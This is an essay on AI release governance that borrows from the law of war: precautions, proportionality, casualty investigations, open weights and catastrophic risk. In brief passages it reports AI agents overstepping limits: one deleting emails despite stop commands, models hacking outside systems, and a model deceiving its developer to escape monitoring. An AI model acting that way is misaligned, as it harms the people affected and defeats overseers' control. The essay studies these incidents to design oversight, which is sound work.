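A developer can't fully cancel or suspend the deployment of a model once others have downloaded its weights. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the French company Mistral had released the weights of Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters. Amazon followed on 1 December with Ergo (The Rundown AI, *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*). Either company could delete its download page and publish a corrected version, but it couldn't make anyone delete a copy.

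In 2023, Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model. Someone leaked them within about a week, and Meta's takedown requests did not stop the copies from spreading.

Large 4's size would make some of its use easier to stop. At one byte per parameter, it would occupy about a terabyte of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has, so many people would need a hosting company to run it. Mistral or a government could ask those companies to stop hosting it. But a criminal group or a foreign state with suitable machines could keep running it, and they are among the users a developer would most want to stop.

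Some older cruise missiles are a fair comparison, because nobody could redirect them if a crowd gathered at the target during a flight that might last an hour. Before firing one, a commander had to know what the target would look like when the missile arrived, not just at launch. Newer versions of the American Tomahawk can receive a new target in flight. The treaty does not say that a weapon that can't be redirected requires more verification, but an attacker would need more to keep the risk of a mistake equally low.

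Let *m* be the chance that testing an AI model before release misses a serious danger, *H* the harm if nobody intervenes, and *q* the chance that a developer hosting the model would notice the danger and stop it in time. The expected harm is *mH* with open weights and *m*(1 − *q*)*H* with hosted access. If *q* is 80%, a 5% chance of missing the danger in a hosted model produces the same expected harm as a 1% chance with open weights, so tests for an open release would have to miss dangers one-fifth as often.

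The result depends on *q*, which a developer can easily overestimate. If the harm takes only seven seconds, or a thief has already copied the weights, hosted access offers little more protection than an open release. A developer that wants credit for its ability to withdraw a model should therefore have to test its monitoring and off switch and publish the results.

More testing also cannot settle everything, because an open model may stay in use for years and nobody can test it now with tools that do not yet exist. The law of war deals with a similar problem by limiting how long some weapons remain dangerous. A 1907 Hague convention prohibits drifting contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour of leaving their user's control. Under the 1996 landmines treaty, at least 90% of anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or artillery must destroy themselves within 30 days, with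 a backup that disables nearly all the rest. Downloaded weights have no such time limit, so the developer has to be confident about a much longer period.

### The case for open release

Defenders of open weights can point to the suspension of Fable 5. A hospital that runs Ergo on its own machines will not lose it over a disagreement between a company and a government, and no later owner of Amazon can change the model without the hospital's consent. For the hospital, the fact that nobody can withdraw the model is a safety feature. Outside researchers can also examine open weights directly and may find dangers that the developer missed.

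The other main reply is that Ergo may add little marginal risk, because someone who wants help writing malicious code may already have better options. On Amazon's own coding test, Ergo completed 65% of tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 85%, and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests. In July 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration took a similar view of the models then available, finding too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommending that the government monitor the risks instead.

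These are good reasons to release some models openly, but they don't refute the argument that an open release needs more verification than hosted access to the same model. A weak open model may still need less testing than a powerful hosted one, because a low *H* in the formula can compensate for the lack of a switch. Coding scores are poor evidence that *H* is low, though, because they don't measure biological knowledge or how the model behaves once users have removed its safeguards.

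A developer could also host a model for several months before publishing the weights. During that time, real use would reveal some of the dangers that tests had missed, and the developer could still intervene. Defenders would also have longer to prepare. The hospital would get its permanent copy later, but that delay seems acceptable if the model is near the frontier.

Hosted use would not show what people can do after they retrain the model to remove its refusals, so the developer has to try this itself before releasing the weights. OpenAI did so before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, training a version to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It concluded that even this version did not reach its High threshold. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had postponed the release in July for more safety testing, noting that nobody could pull the weights back once they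 were out.

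## Records, investigations and penalties

Article 57 is almost fifty years old, so a developer thinking of copying it can look at how well armed forces have followed it and what happened when they did not. Much of the most detailed evidence concerns the United States, because a journalist sued its military for thousands of pages of internal files.

### The crime of an excessive attack

Most breaches of Article 57 are not crimes in themselves under the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court. The treaty criminalises knowingly launching a clearly excessive attack, but not failing to verify a target, choose a smaller bomb or give a warning. The crime of excessive attack also applies only in wars between states, so it would not cover a government that shells a town to defeat rebels.

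Prosecutors don't have to prove that anyone died, because the crime is complete once the attacker launches the attack. But under the court's official list of elements, they must prove that the attacker personally judged that the harm would be clearly excessive. Read literally, this requirement protects an attacker who never considered whether it would be. The Galić test would not, because it depends on what a reasonably well-informed person would have expected.

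Careless mistakes are also hard to prosecute. Hathaway and Khan (2024), in *“Mistakes” in War*, find that the Yugoslav tribunal and the special court for Sierra Leone accepted recklessness, or seeing a serious risk and going ahead anyway, as enough for some war crimes. The Rome Statute normally requires intent and knowledge, and a mistake about the facts is a defence if it means the accused lacked the required intent or knowledge. If a commander bombs a wedding, honestly believing it is a meeting of enemy officers, the International Criminal Court will struggle to convict, even if the commander ignored good reasons for doubt.

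In 2024 the International Criminal Court issued warrants accusing four senior Russians of launching excessive attacks in missile strikes on Ukraine's electricity network. The court had not convicted anyone of that crime by then. Russia rejects its jurisdiction.

### Shells in Knin

Ante Gotovina commanded Croatian forces that shelled Knin and other Serb-held towns in August 1995. In 2011 a trial chamber of the Yugoslav tribunal sentenced him to 24 years in prison, partly for unlawful attacks on the towns. The judges assumed that a shell landing within 200 metres of a military target had been aimed at it, and they relied heavily on the shells that landed further away as evidence that the Croatians had fired at civilian areas.

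All five appeal judges agreed in November 2012 that the trial chamber had not justified the 200-metre limit. Three held that the remaining evidence, including an order to put Knin under artillery fire, could not support the finding of unlawful shelling, and acquitted Gotovina. The two dissenting judges objected that the majority had not said what the correct standard was.

The limit mattered because artillery is inaccurate. Suppose that 900 shells fall on a town and 45 of them land more than 200 metres from any military target. If 5% of well-aimed shells normally miss by that much, lawful fire would produce about 45 such misses. If only 0.1% do, it would produce about one, and the other 44 would need another explanation. The locations of the impacts alone are not enough to determine which rate is correct.

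The trial chamber had also found it disproportionate to fire at an apartment building where the Serb leader Milan Martić lived. The appeal judges faulted this finding because the chamber had not properly assessed the military advantage of hitting Martić or established what harm the shells had done.

Cox (2023), in *The Al-Ahli Hospital Explosion in Gaza*, makes a related objection to a speech in which the UN secretary-general listed civilian suffering in several wars without testing any attack against the legal rules. The attacker holds most of the evidence needed for such a test, and it may take years to emerge. Trumbull (2026), in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict*, therefore argues that this law is poorly suited to providing the quick legal clarity the public wants after a deadly strike.

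An investigator would have the same problem after someone used an AI model to cause a disaster. The damage would justify an inquiry, but it would not show whether the release had been careless. To judge that, the investigator would need to know what the tests had found and which safer options the developer had rejected.

### The American casualty files

*Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan, 2021) examined 1,311 of at least 2,866 reports in which the American military assessed claims that its air war in Iraq and Syria had harmed civilians. The reports cover strikes between September 2014 and January 2018. The military judged 216 of the claims credible, meaning that a strike had more likely than not caused civilian casualties.

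The New York Times, which published the review, also sent reporters to the sites of 60 credible cases and about three dozen others. The table compares the causes in the military's files with what the reporters found. A strike could have more than one cause.

| Cause of civilian harm | In the military's files | At the sites reporters visited |
|---|---|---|
| Misidentified target | 4% of cases | 17% of incidents and nearly a third of casualties |
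| Failure to detect civilians | A fifth of cases | 37% of credible cases and nearly three-quarters of casualties |
| Secondary explosions | Nearly a third of casualties | Half of casualties |
| Civilians entering the area after launch | More than half of cases, but 10% of casualties | No figure |

The sites were not a random sample, so the gap between 4% and 17% does not prove that the military missed three-quarters of its misidentifications. But two researchers on a 2018 Pentagon study had predicted an undercount, because few American troops were on the ground to discover such mistakes. The last row shows that counting cases can mislead, because the most common cause in the files, which was also the easiest to regard as bad luck, accounted for little of the harm.

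The gap between forecast and actual deaths was very large in some of the cases Khan describes, though Khan gives no average. Before an attack on a car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, in June 2015, planners changed their choice of munitions until their model predicted no civilian deaths. The Dutch air force, which was to drop the bombs, would accept no other forecast. When the factory was bombed, the explosives inside blew up, and the military's own investigation found that as many as 70 people had died. In January 2017 a planned strike in Mosul, also with a forecast of zero, killed 16 civilians. After reviewing 82 seconds of video, officers rejected the claim of civilian deaths, and the Pentagon did not acknowledge them until September 2020.

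These investigations were rarely thorough. In the 1,311 reports, investigators visited only one site and interviewed witnesses or survivors in only two cases. Units often reviewed their own strikes. More than half of the rejected claims failed because staff could not match them to a specific recorded strike, although the military knew that some of its strike logs were incomplete. At sites that journalists or aid groups had not already investigated in person, reporters found nearly twice as many deaths as the military had acknowledged.

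None of the files contained a finding of wrongdoing or a disciplinary action. The military did discipline 16 people after an American gunship killed 42 patients and staff at a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, but concluded that nobody had committed a war crime. Hathaway and Khan know of no court that has held an American service member criminally responsible for a mistake of this kind.

A military spokesman, Captain Bill Urban, replied that an honest mistake made on the best available information is not in itself a reason for discipline, and that investigators often could not reach sites in hostile territory. Both points are fair, but investigators who rarely look beyond their own video cannot easily tell an honest mistake from a careless one.

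The files also cannot show how often precautions worked, because they cover only strikes that someone said had harmed civilians. American forces carried out more than 50,000 strikes in Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan over about five years. The files do record some successes. In Mosul in March 2017, for example, a crew twice held fire because civilians had come into view, before carrying out a strike that killed a man pushing a cart.

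### The 2022 plan and faster wars

In August 2022 the Pentagon published an action plan that addressed many of these failures. It called for standard procedures for assessing reports of harm, a shared database, specialist staff in the regional commands, and a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to advise them. Congress wrote the centre into law that December, but its staff was still cut in 2025.

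Nobody can now say how well the full plan would have worked. A developer's safety team has a similar weakness, because the executives whose decisions it questions usually control its budget.

Other armed forces appear to be checking their targets less carefully. In *Speed, Scale and Disregard*, McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard (2026) reviewed six conflict areas, including Gaza, Sudan and Ukraine, for the Norwegian Refugee Council. They conclude that armies and armed groups are striking a widening range of targets, faster and with less rigorous vetting. Drones are now the largest cause of civilian deaths in several of these places, and AI systems suggest targets faster than people can properly review them.

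The council works where the need for aid is greatest, so its six cases provide little evidence about the most careful armies. They also include many deliberate attacks on civilians, which a better checklist would not have prevented. The finding about speed is more relevant to AI companies. A month-long review was adequate when a company released two models a year, but a company that releases one every few weeks has to hire more reviewers or review each model less thoroughly.

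### Whether the procedure excuses the harm

Some critics think the law does harm by making civilian deaths respectable. In 1994 the legal scholars Chris af Jochnick and Roger Normand argued that states had written the laws of war to leave military conduct largely unrestrained, and that the appearance of legality shielded this conduct from criticism. Völkerrechtsblog's *How Law Can Make War Inhumane and Banal*, a review of a book on military lawyers, concludes that lawyers cannot undo the dehumanising nature of war, and looks for an answer that combines law with politics.

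Lawrence Lewis, one of the researchers on the 2018 Pentagon study, told Khan that American forces had used precise weapons to make attacks they might not have made before, such as strikes in city streets, rather than to reduce the risk to civilians. A former senior official called the procedures a "psychological veneer" for the people involved, who could tell themselves that they had followed the process and that bad things sometimes happen.

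Andresen argues in *It's Time to Rethink the Law of Armed Conflict* that the law was never designed for modern air war. Its protections depend on fighters and civilians being mostly in different places, and the delegates who negotiated the 1977 Protocol said openly that the rules would fail if they no longer were. Andresen finds no evidence that the American-led strikes in Iraq and Syria were generally unlawful. Yet the monitoring group Airwars has corroborated reports of between 8,252 and 13,157 civilian deaths from them, roughly six to nine times the military's count of 1,417.

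States had considered stricter rules before. The draft Hague Rules of Air Warfare of 1923 would have barred aircraft from bombing a military target if they could not do so without indiscriminately bombing civilians, but states never adopted the draft as a treaty. Andresen proposes judging an attack by whether the whole area it affects is military or civilian, and making precautions central to the law. Under this proposal, commanders would also have to consider data on how similar strikes had damaged their own side's interests in the months and years afterward.

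The main reply to the critics is that weaker rules would probably kill more people. Andresen agrees, and argues that even lawful bombing tends to work against military success. Schmitt and Jensen's *Law as "Friction"* (2026) also argues that assessments of war misjudge the effects of compliance when they treat it merely as a constraint. There is some evidence for a military benefit. In 2010 the political scientist Luke Condra and colleagues estimated that a typical incident in which international forces killed civilians in Afghanistan led to six more violent incidents in an average-sized district over the next six weeks.

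That is a good reason for restraint when an army needs the support of local people, but it will not persuade an army that wants to terrorise them or drive them out.

A procedure can become a way of obtaining permission, as critics say and as happened at Hawija. Abolishing the forecast would not have saved anyone there. It would have helped more to stop the planners from adjusting the inputs until the forecast was zero, or to require someone else to ask what the car-bomb factory contained.

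Lewis's remark about precise weapons may also apply to AI safeguards. The classifiers on Fable 5 made its public release much safer, but they also made that release possible. The public may have gained on balance, since Fable 5 is useful. Still, a developer cannot show that better safeguards have reduced the total risk unless it also counts the releases it would not have made without them.

### What holds developers to their own rules

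Anthropic reveals more about its decisions in its risk reports than an army usually does, and METR has disagreed with the company in its reviews of those reports. But METR reviews what Anthropic agrees to show it, and Anthropic could have stopped METR from publishing at least one review. In November Amodei proposed a law that would place outside evaluators inside AI companies. These evaluators would be more useful if they could choose which files to open and publish their conclusions without the company's permission.

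SB 53 makes some of a company's promises enforceable. California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if a large developer breaks its own published framework, makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or fails to report a critical safety incident. The maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the law's $500 million threshold, and it is trivial for the largest developers. A developer may also rewrite its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

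Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the definition is narrow. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its own developer to escape monitoring counts only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Claude's four break-ins at outside organisations did not injure anyone, so they may fall outside the definition, even though other developers could learn from such near misses.

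Under the EU's Code of Practice, companies report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights, within five days, and a death within ten. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The reports go to the EU's AI Office, so the public may never see them.

US federal law could also weaken the state rules. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (October 2026), Mowshowitz thought a leaked draft of a federal bill by Anthropic was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

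The White House accord of 29 September is the weakest of these arrangements, although its layers of internal and outside checks are sensible. The board committee that receives the results must ensure that the company fixes any problems. But the accord sets no penalty, and Mascellino mentions no duty to show the auditor's findings to the government or the public.

The signatories promised to meet regularly to set standards, and the accord acknowledges that governments might later turn its measures into law. Basu reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as if the work were finished. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An auditor who checks only whether controls are running might not learn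 of such warnings.

Courts can force a company to hand over documents like these. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that AI companies now face lawsuits over loss of control. According to Claims Journal, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division on 12 November, asking a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. The suit cites warnings about the danger from the companies' leaders. If frank warnings can be used against a company in court, its lawyers may advise staff to write fewer of them. That is a reason for the law to require a record instead of leaving it to the company.

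### A record made before the release

The most useful thing to copy from military investigations is the set of records they use. A casualty assessment usually drew on the intelligence about the target, the forecast of civilian deaths, the precautions taken, the video and the messages between the people involved. Much of this material existed before anyone knew how the strike would turn out. Khan could compare the forecasts with the results only because planners had written the forecasts down.

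Before each major release, a developer could record:

- what its tests showed about the model and its safeguards, and what doubts remained
- its forecast of harm, as a range with the assumptions behind it
- the safer options it considered and why it rejected them
- objections from staff, in their own words
- who approved the release, and when.

Parts of this record would have to stay secret, but the developer could publish a hash of the whole file on the day of release, as Anthropic does for unpatched software flaws. A court or regulator could later use the hash to check that nobody had altered the file. The record should also include earlier versions of the forecast, because at Hawija the final figure was zero and the warning lay in the many attempts needed to reach it.

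The person who investigates an incident should not report to anyone who approved the release. The Air Force's inspector general, who was outside the chain of command for the Kabul strike, identified errors that the strike team had missed. A company could appoint its outside evaluator as investigator in advance, with the right to see the file and interview staff.

Investigators also need reports from outsiders. Airwars, which has no access to American strike logs, supplied most of the claims that the military assessed. If an AI agent breaks into someone's computer, the victim may likewise not know which model did it, so the developer should have to search its own logs before rejecting the complaint. The developer should also examine a random sample of releases and transcripts that nobody has complained about, because the gap between 4% and 17% suggests that an organisation can badly underestimate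 the mistakes it is least able to notice.

A standard list of causes would make patterns easier to see. The American forms had no specific boxes for the factors behind a fatal error, and only about a quarter of the files included any further review, recommendations or lessons. If a developer recorded that three otherwise unrelated incidents had all begun with a misconfigured test environment, it would know what to fix first.

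Punishing individuals would probably do less good. Hathaway and Khan argue that wider criminal liability will not reduce errors caused by faulty systems, and they would instead emphasise the state's legal duty to correct those systems. A state that breaks the law of armed conflict also owes full reparation, even if no individual is guilty of a crime. The American files record fewer than a dozen condolence payments.

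This approach suits a company. After the classifiers failed to run on Anthropic's feedback platforms for almost a year, it would have been hard to find one person to blame, and blaming someone would not have revealed which other platforms had the same fault. The company could still be required to explain the failure publicly, repair it by a fixed date and compensate anyone harmed. Only people who falsify the record or knowingly ignore it would face personal penalties.

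## Where the comparison fails

A developer could keep perfect records and follow every step adapted from Article 57, and still have no right to endanger strangers. States wrote the law of war for armed conflict, and several of its assumptions do not hold for a company selling a product in peacetime. A developer can account for most of these differences by changing the borrowed procedure, but one of them makes the proportionality rule fail.

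### A permission that exists only in war

Article 57 limits a permission that peacetime law does not give. After taking the required precautions, a pilot may bomb an ammunition depot knowing that a family next door will probably die, as long as the expected harm is not excessive. Police who found a gang's ammunition in the same building could not lawfully blow it up on the same reasoning.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, explain how the human right to life applies in both war and peacetime. The right forbids "arbitrary" killing, and killing that complies with the law of war does not count as arbitrary. In peacetime, a state may typically use lethal force only to stop an imminent threat to life. The UN's Human Rights Committee treats a killing as arbitrary if it had no basis in law, was disproportionate to its purpose, or was unnecessary because less harmful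 means were available.

The usual moral defence of the wartime permission is the doctrine of double effect, which philosophers trace to Thomas Aquinas's account of self-defence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives the traditional conditions under which someone may do a thing that has both a good and a bad effect:

- The act is good in itself, or at least neutral.
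- The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
- The bad effect is not the means of producing the good one.
- The reason for acting is serious enough to justify allowing the bad effect.

A bomber who aims at a factory and expects some civilians nearby to die can meet all four conditions, but one who kills the same number of civilians to break the enemy's morale cannot, because he intends their deaths as a means. Michael Walzer argued in 1977 that attackers must also accept extra risk, or give up some benefit, to reduce the harm they foresee. This requirement is close to the duty to choose the least harmful means.

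A developer that wants nobody to misuse its model easily meets the first three conditions of double effect, but the last, a serious enough reason to accept the harm, is harder to meet. Critics complain that the doctrine is vague and that other principles have to justify the harm. In war the reason is usually the need to defeat an armed enemy. A developer would need a reason of its own, and building a better coding assistant is not obviously serious enough. The developer would also be relying on a disputed defence, since the philosopher Frances Kamm criticises double effect as a justification even for unintended deaths in war.

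A developer can reply that peacetime law accepts some deadly activities too. In cases about a waste site and a reservoir near people's homes, the European Court of Human Rights required states to regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of such activities, but did not require them to close every dangerous site. Releasing a model is more like running a reservoir than shooting someone, since the developer creates a risk without knowing who, if anyone, will die.

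The reservoir comparison is right about risk, but a reservoir operates under public rules, and its owner's belief that the water is worth the danger does not make it lawful. Developers can address this difference by using the procedure borrowed from the law of precautions only to forbid releases. They would stop a release if the expected harm was excessive, but would still need authority from elsewhere to proceed if it was acceptable. Most of the procedure would stay the same, since the Human Rights Committee's test also considers proportionality and less harmful means.

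### A short attack and a long deployment

An air strike takes minutes and has a particular target. A deployment may last months and reach hundreds of millions of people, so the developer has no obvious unit to assess. Suppose a model takes part in a billion conversations a day, and one in a billion contributes to a death. The risk in any single conversation is too small to notice, but the model contributes to 365 deaths a year.

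Lawyers face a similar problem with long bombing campaigns. A trial chamber of the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal commented on it in January 2000, in a case about the 1993 massacre of Muslims by Bosnian Croat forces in the village of Ahmići. According to the tribunal's own summary, *The Prosecutor v. Zoran Kupreskic* (ICTY, 2000), the chamber remarked that repeated attacks on military targets that also harm civilians may be unlawful because of their cumulative effect, if all or most of them fall in a grey area between clearly lawful and unlawful.

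The chamber gave this as an example of applying the Martens clause, an old treaty provision that protects people under general principles of humanity where no specific rule does. The case was about a massacre, and the chamber did not need the point to decide it, so the remark has limited authority.

The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing for the tribunal's prosecutor read the passage narrowly. In its report, published by the ICTY, the committee called the passage progressive but ambiguous and rejected the idea that lawful attacks can become a crime merely by adding up. It took the judges to mean that all the civilian victims should be compared with the goals of the whole campaign. According to *The Administration of Justice and Human Rights* (2000), Cassese was furious and told a conference in Geneva that the committee had treated the three judges as incompetents. That statement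 came from the Centre Europe-Tiers Monde and the American Association of Jurists, both hostile to the NATO campaign.

The judges wrote about doubtful attacks and the committee about lawful ones, so the two sides were partly talking about different things. Suppose ten attacks each have an independent 80% chance of being lawful. The chance that all ten are lawful is about 11%, and on average two will be unlawful. If each had a 99.9% chance, all ten would be lawful 99% of the time. A long run of doubtful decisions is therefore good evidence that somebody broke the law, even if nobody can tell which decision was wrong. Similarly, if a developer is only fairly sure at each release that the harm is not excessive, a long run of releases is good evidence that the harm from at least one was excessive.

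Assessing harm in total can also make it look smaller. Attacking states generally prefer to assess a whole campaign, according to an article in the legal magazine JUSTICE, because strikes that caused little damage then offset those that caused a lot. NATO flew 10,484 strike sorties in 1999 and killed about 500 civilians, or one for every 21 sorties. But twelve of the 90 deadly incidents that Human Rights Watch documented accounted for nearly two-thirds of the deaths. Similarly, a low average harm per conversation could hide one very dangerous use of a model.

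Some harm appears only when many small effects are added together. A Just Security article describes "cumulative civilian harm" as a developing concept that includes trauma, economic decline and failing infrastructure as well as deaths from repeated attacks. A peacetime example would be a chatbot that made millions of anxious people slightly more anxious, since no single conversation would look harmful. Existing law may already address part of this harm. Diamond and van Benthem examine how far the duty of constant care and the proportionality rule cover accumulated mental harm, and argue that parties to a conflict must set up a framework for applying these protections.

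Researchers have also proposed a test of "strategic proportionality", which would weigh cumulative harm against an army's clearly defined strategic objectives, in addition to the test for each attack. A developer could repair the comparison in the same way, by assessing each major release or change separately and also assessing the whole deployment over a fixed period, such as six months. Harm from earlier periods should stay in the total, because the proportionality rule weighs only expected harm and would otherwise leave out deaths that had already happened.

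### Harm through users and from the model itself

A bomb lands roughly where someone aimed it, but a model may cause harm because a user chose to misuse it or because the model took a harmful action nobody asked for.

One part of the law of war seems to excuse developers from responsibility for misuse. The ICRC's 2009 guidance covers when civilians take a direct enough part in the fighting to lose their protection from attack. Under its test, as Saito, Godsoe and Tan (2026) explain in *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*, the civilian's act must bring about the harm in one step or be an integral part of a coordinated operation that does. Someone who makes weapons normally contributes only indirectly, even if the attack could not have happened without them. By analogy, the developer would be the weapons maker and the user the attacker.

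But that test decides whom an army may shoot, and its narrowness protects factory workers and scientists. It isn't meant to settle which harms a planner must count, and these increasingly include foreseeable knock-on harm. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that AI rules should follow the law of war and judge systems by their intended use and foreseeable effects instead of the hardware that trained them. For decisions to deploy AI, foreseeable effects matter more than intended use, because developers rarely intend misuse but can often foresee it.

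The user's choice is therefore a minor difference. It may reduce the developer's share of the blame, but the developer should still include the harm in its forecast. A developer that hosts its own model also handles every request, so it remains much more involved than a factory that shipped a rifle years ago. However, people who misuse models adapt to the safeguards, so a forecast of misuse goes out of date faster than an estimate of a bomb's blast radius.

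The comparison is harder to apply to harm from the model's own actions. Under the ICRC's guidance, someone who lays a mine can count as a direct cause of the harm, however long the mine takes to explode. Saito and colleagues say this is because the person built the important decisions into the device. Someone who launches an autonomous hacking system may give it only a broad goal and leave it to choose the targets and methods. They find that the guidance would class that person with weapons makers, which defeats the guidance's purpose. They also find that existing technical tools for governing AI do not record how much a person had decided before the launch.

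Ordinary users already run systems like this. In February 2026, someone told an agent to review an inbox and suggest which emails to delete, but to take no action. When its software condensed the earlier part of the conversation, the agent lost that restriction and began deleting emails. It kept deleting them despite repeated commands to stop, until the user shut down the process.

Autonomous weapons raise the same difficulty, and the ICRC wants states to prohibit any whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Such a rule, applied strictly, might forbid all frontier models. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, reply that predictability is a matter of degree, and that a highly unpredictable system might be acceptable if it could do very little harm. They point out that a system's hardware and software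 limit its possible actions, even when nobody can predict which ones it will take.

This suggests repairing the comparison with a further rule: a developer that cannot predict a model's behaviour should restrict its access and permissions until the worst action it can still take is tolerable. An agent that could only suggest deletions would have deleted nothing, whatever it had forgotten. This approach depends on the restrictions holding, and they did not hold at OpenAI in September.

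### Small chances of enormous harm

A conventional strike can kill only the limited number of people within range of its blast. A frontier model might, with low probability, escape human control or help someone start a pandemic, and the harm might then extend to everyone alive.

Suppose a release has a 0.1% chance of causing ten million deaths:

0.001 × 10,000,000 = 10,000 expected deaths.

A release that was certain to kill 10,000 people would have the same expected harm, but the public would see those deaths and could demand that the developer withdraw the model. The 0.1% gamble would most likely kill nobody, and the developer might take that as proof that the model was safe and gamble again. The chance of at least one disaster would be about 10% after 100 independent releases like this, and just over 50% after 693.

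The estimate of expected deaths is also unreliable, because tests that catch common failures cannot easily distinguish a 0.1% chance of disaster from a 1% chance. At 1%, expected deaths would be 100,000 instead of 10,000.

The proportionality rule works badly for such a risk, however lawyers read the word "expected". If it covers only harm that is likely, a commander can ignore a 0.1% chance of ten million deaths. If it means a statistical average, those deaths count as 10,000, and a large enough benefit can justify them. With the coefficient of 0.25 from the earlier worked example, a release expected to save 40,000 lives would pass. The permitted harm rises with the military advantage, even though Sari describes proportionality as an "absolute ceiling" on the incidental harm an attacker may expect to cause.

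A defender of the rule could give extra weight to deaths in very large disasters. If each such death counted as ten, the release would have to save 400,000 lives instead of 40,000. A developer with sufficiently optimistic forecasts could still meet that requirement.

Extinction makes the problem worse. Druzin and colleagues argue that no legitimate goal could justify losing control of AI if the result were the end of humanity. Almost everyone would agree, but a developer has to weigh a chance of extinction, and the rule gives no sensible way to do that. If extinction counts as eight billion deaths, a one-in-a-million chance of it comes to 8,000 expected deaths. Under the rule, that would be less serious than the 0.1% chance of ten million deaths, which comes to 10,000, and everyone who might have lived later would be left out. If extinction counts as infinitely bad, any chance of it outweighs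 every benefit. The rule might then even forbid using a model to prevent another disaster that could end humanity, if the model itself carried a tiny risk of extinction.

The law of war has not resolved such questions even for a single country. In 1996 the International Court of Justice could not say definitively whether a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons in self-defence if its survival was at stake.

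Critics of regulation reply that the benefits of AI are concrete, whereas the risk of extinction is speculative. Druzin and colleagues quote the legal scholar John McGinnis, who finds an "overwhelming case" against regulating AI for existential risks at present. But when *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to assume that companies and governments had adopted cost-effective safety measures, they still gave all 24 risks more than a 5% chance of a catastrophic outcome, and five of them more than 10%. According to the study, biases may have inflated some judgements. The figures also concern AI as a whole, so they give little guidance about any one release.

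McGinnis draws on Cass Sunstein's criticism of the precautionary principle, but Sunstein makes an exception for catastrophes. Under his "Anti-Catastrophe Principle", regulators may act against a potentially catastrophic risk even when nobody can assign it a probability. They should leave a large margin of safety and choose the cheapest measures that achieve it. This principle suits such risks better than proportionality does, though it does not specify how large the margin should be.

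For risks of this size, the proportionality rule fails because of this difference. A developer needs a separate limit on the probability of a vast disaster, and that limit should not rise, however large the promised benefit. The duties to verify, to choose safer means and to suspend remain useful because they don't depend on weighing harm against benefit.

### Who gains and who bears the risk

An air strike mostly endangers people on the enemy's side and benefits people on the attacker's, but an AI model can help and harm the same people, including its users. For instance, a bank's customers are safer if the bank uses a model to repair its software, but they may lose money to a criminal who uses a similar model.

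A military campaign can also endanger the people it is intended to help. In 1999 NATO aircraft bombed a convoy of Albanian refugees during a campaign meant to protect Kosovo's Albanians. Those refugees were entitled to the same precautions as any other civilians, even though their community stood to gain from the campaign.

Imposing a risk on people can sometimes be justified if the same people stand to benefit. A surgeon may perform a dangerous operation because the patient would face a greater danger without it, and a parent may throw a child from a burning building for the same reason. A developer could claim something similar if its model made each person safer overall, but a net gain in safety across the population does not show that each person is safer.

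Suppose a model prevents 1,000 deaths a year and causes 400 in a country of 100 million people. If everyone shares equally in both effects, each person's annual risk of death falls by six in a million. If instead only half the population can use the hospitals that have the model, while everyone is equally exposed to the harm, the risk falls by 16 in a million for those with access and rises by four in a million for the rest. The model still saves a net 600 lives a year, but 50 million people face a higher risk of death.

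Consent would solve this for the people who gave it. If a laboratory knowingly tests a risky agent on its own machines and accepts the damage to them, the developer could reasonably leave that damage out of its calculation. But a developer cannot substitute its own estimate that a stranger will benefit for the stranger's consent. Similarly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a doctor may not hasten a terminally ill patient's death out of compassion if the patient doesn't want it. Terms of service do little to establish consent, because few users read them and the victim of a break-in may never have used the model.

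Compensation can repair financial losses, and having to pay it gives the developer a reason to prevent them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* warns of moral hazard when harm falls on users and the wider community while competition discourages companies from taking precautions. But money cannot restore a life, and a developer that had set aside enough to compensate for the deaths it expected might come to see the payment as the price of causing those deaths.

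The developer can correct for this difference by assessing the people who gain least separately from everyone else. Giving a veto to any group that gains nothing would stop almost every new technology, so the assessment should include whatever the developer does for the group. In the example, the developer could give the other hospitals access, pay for security in the places most exposed to attack, and guarantee compensation. If the group would still bear a serious risk for little in return, saving 600 lives nationally should not be enough to justify deployment.

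### What entitles a company to decide

A commander acts for a state, but enemy civilians never gave the commander authority over their lives. The commander may weigh their deaths against military advantage because states have made and accepted law that allows this, both for themselves and for their enemies. No such law allows a developer to weigh the harm its model might do to others, and the developer stands to profit from deciding to deploy.

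Carmakers work within public rules about which cars they may sell, and courts can make them pay if they are careless. Frontier developers still mostly set their own limits. They could object that companies make decisions about strangers' lives all the time without being elected, as a carmaker does when it sells cars knowing that some will kill pedestrians, but their position differs from the carmaker's because they face fewer outside limits on those decisions.

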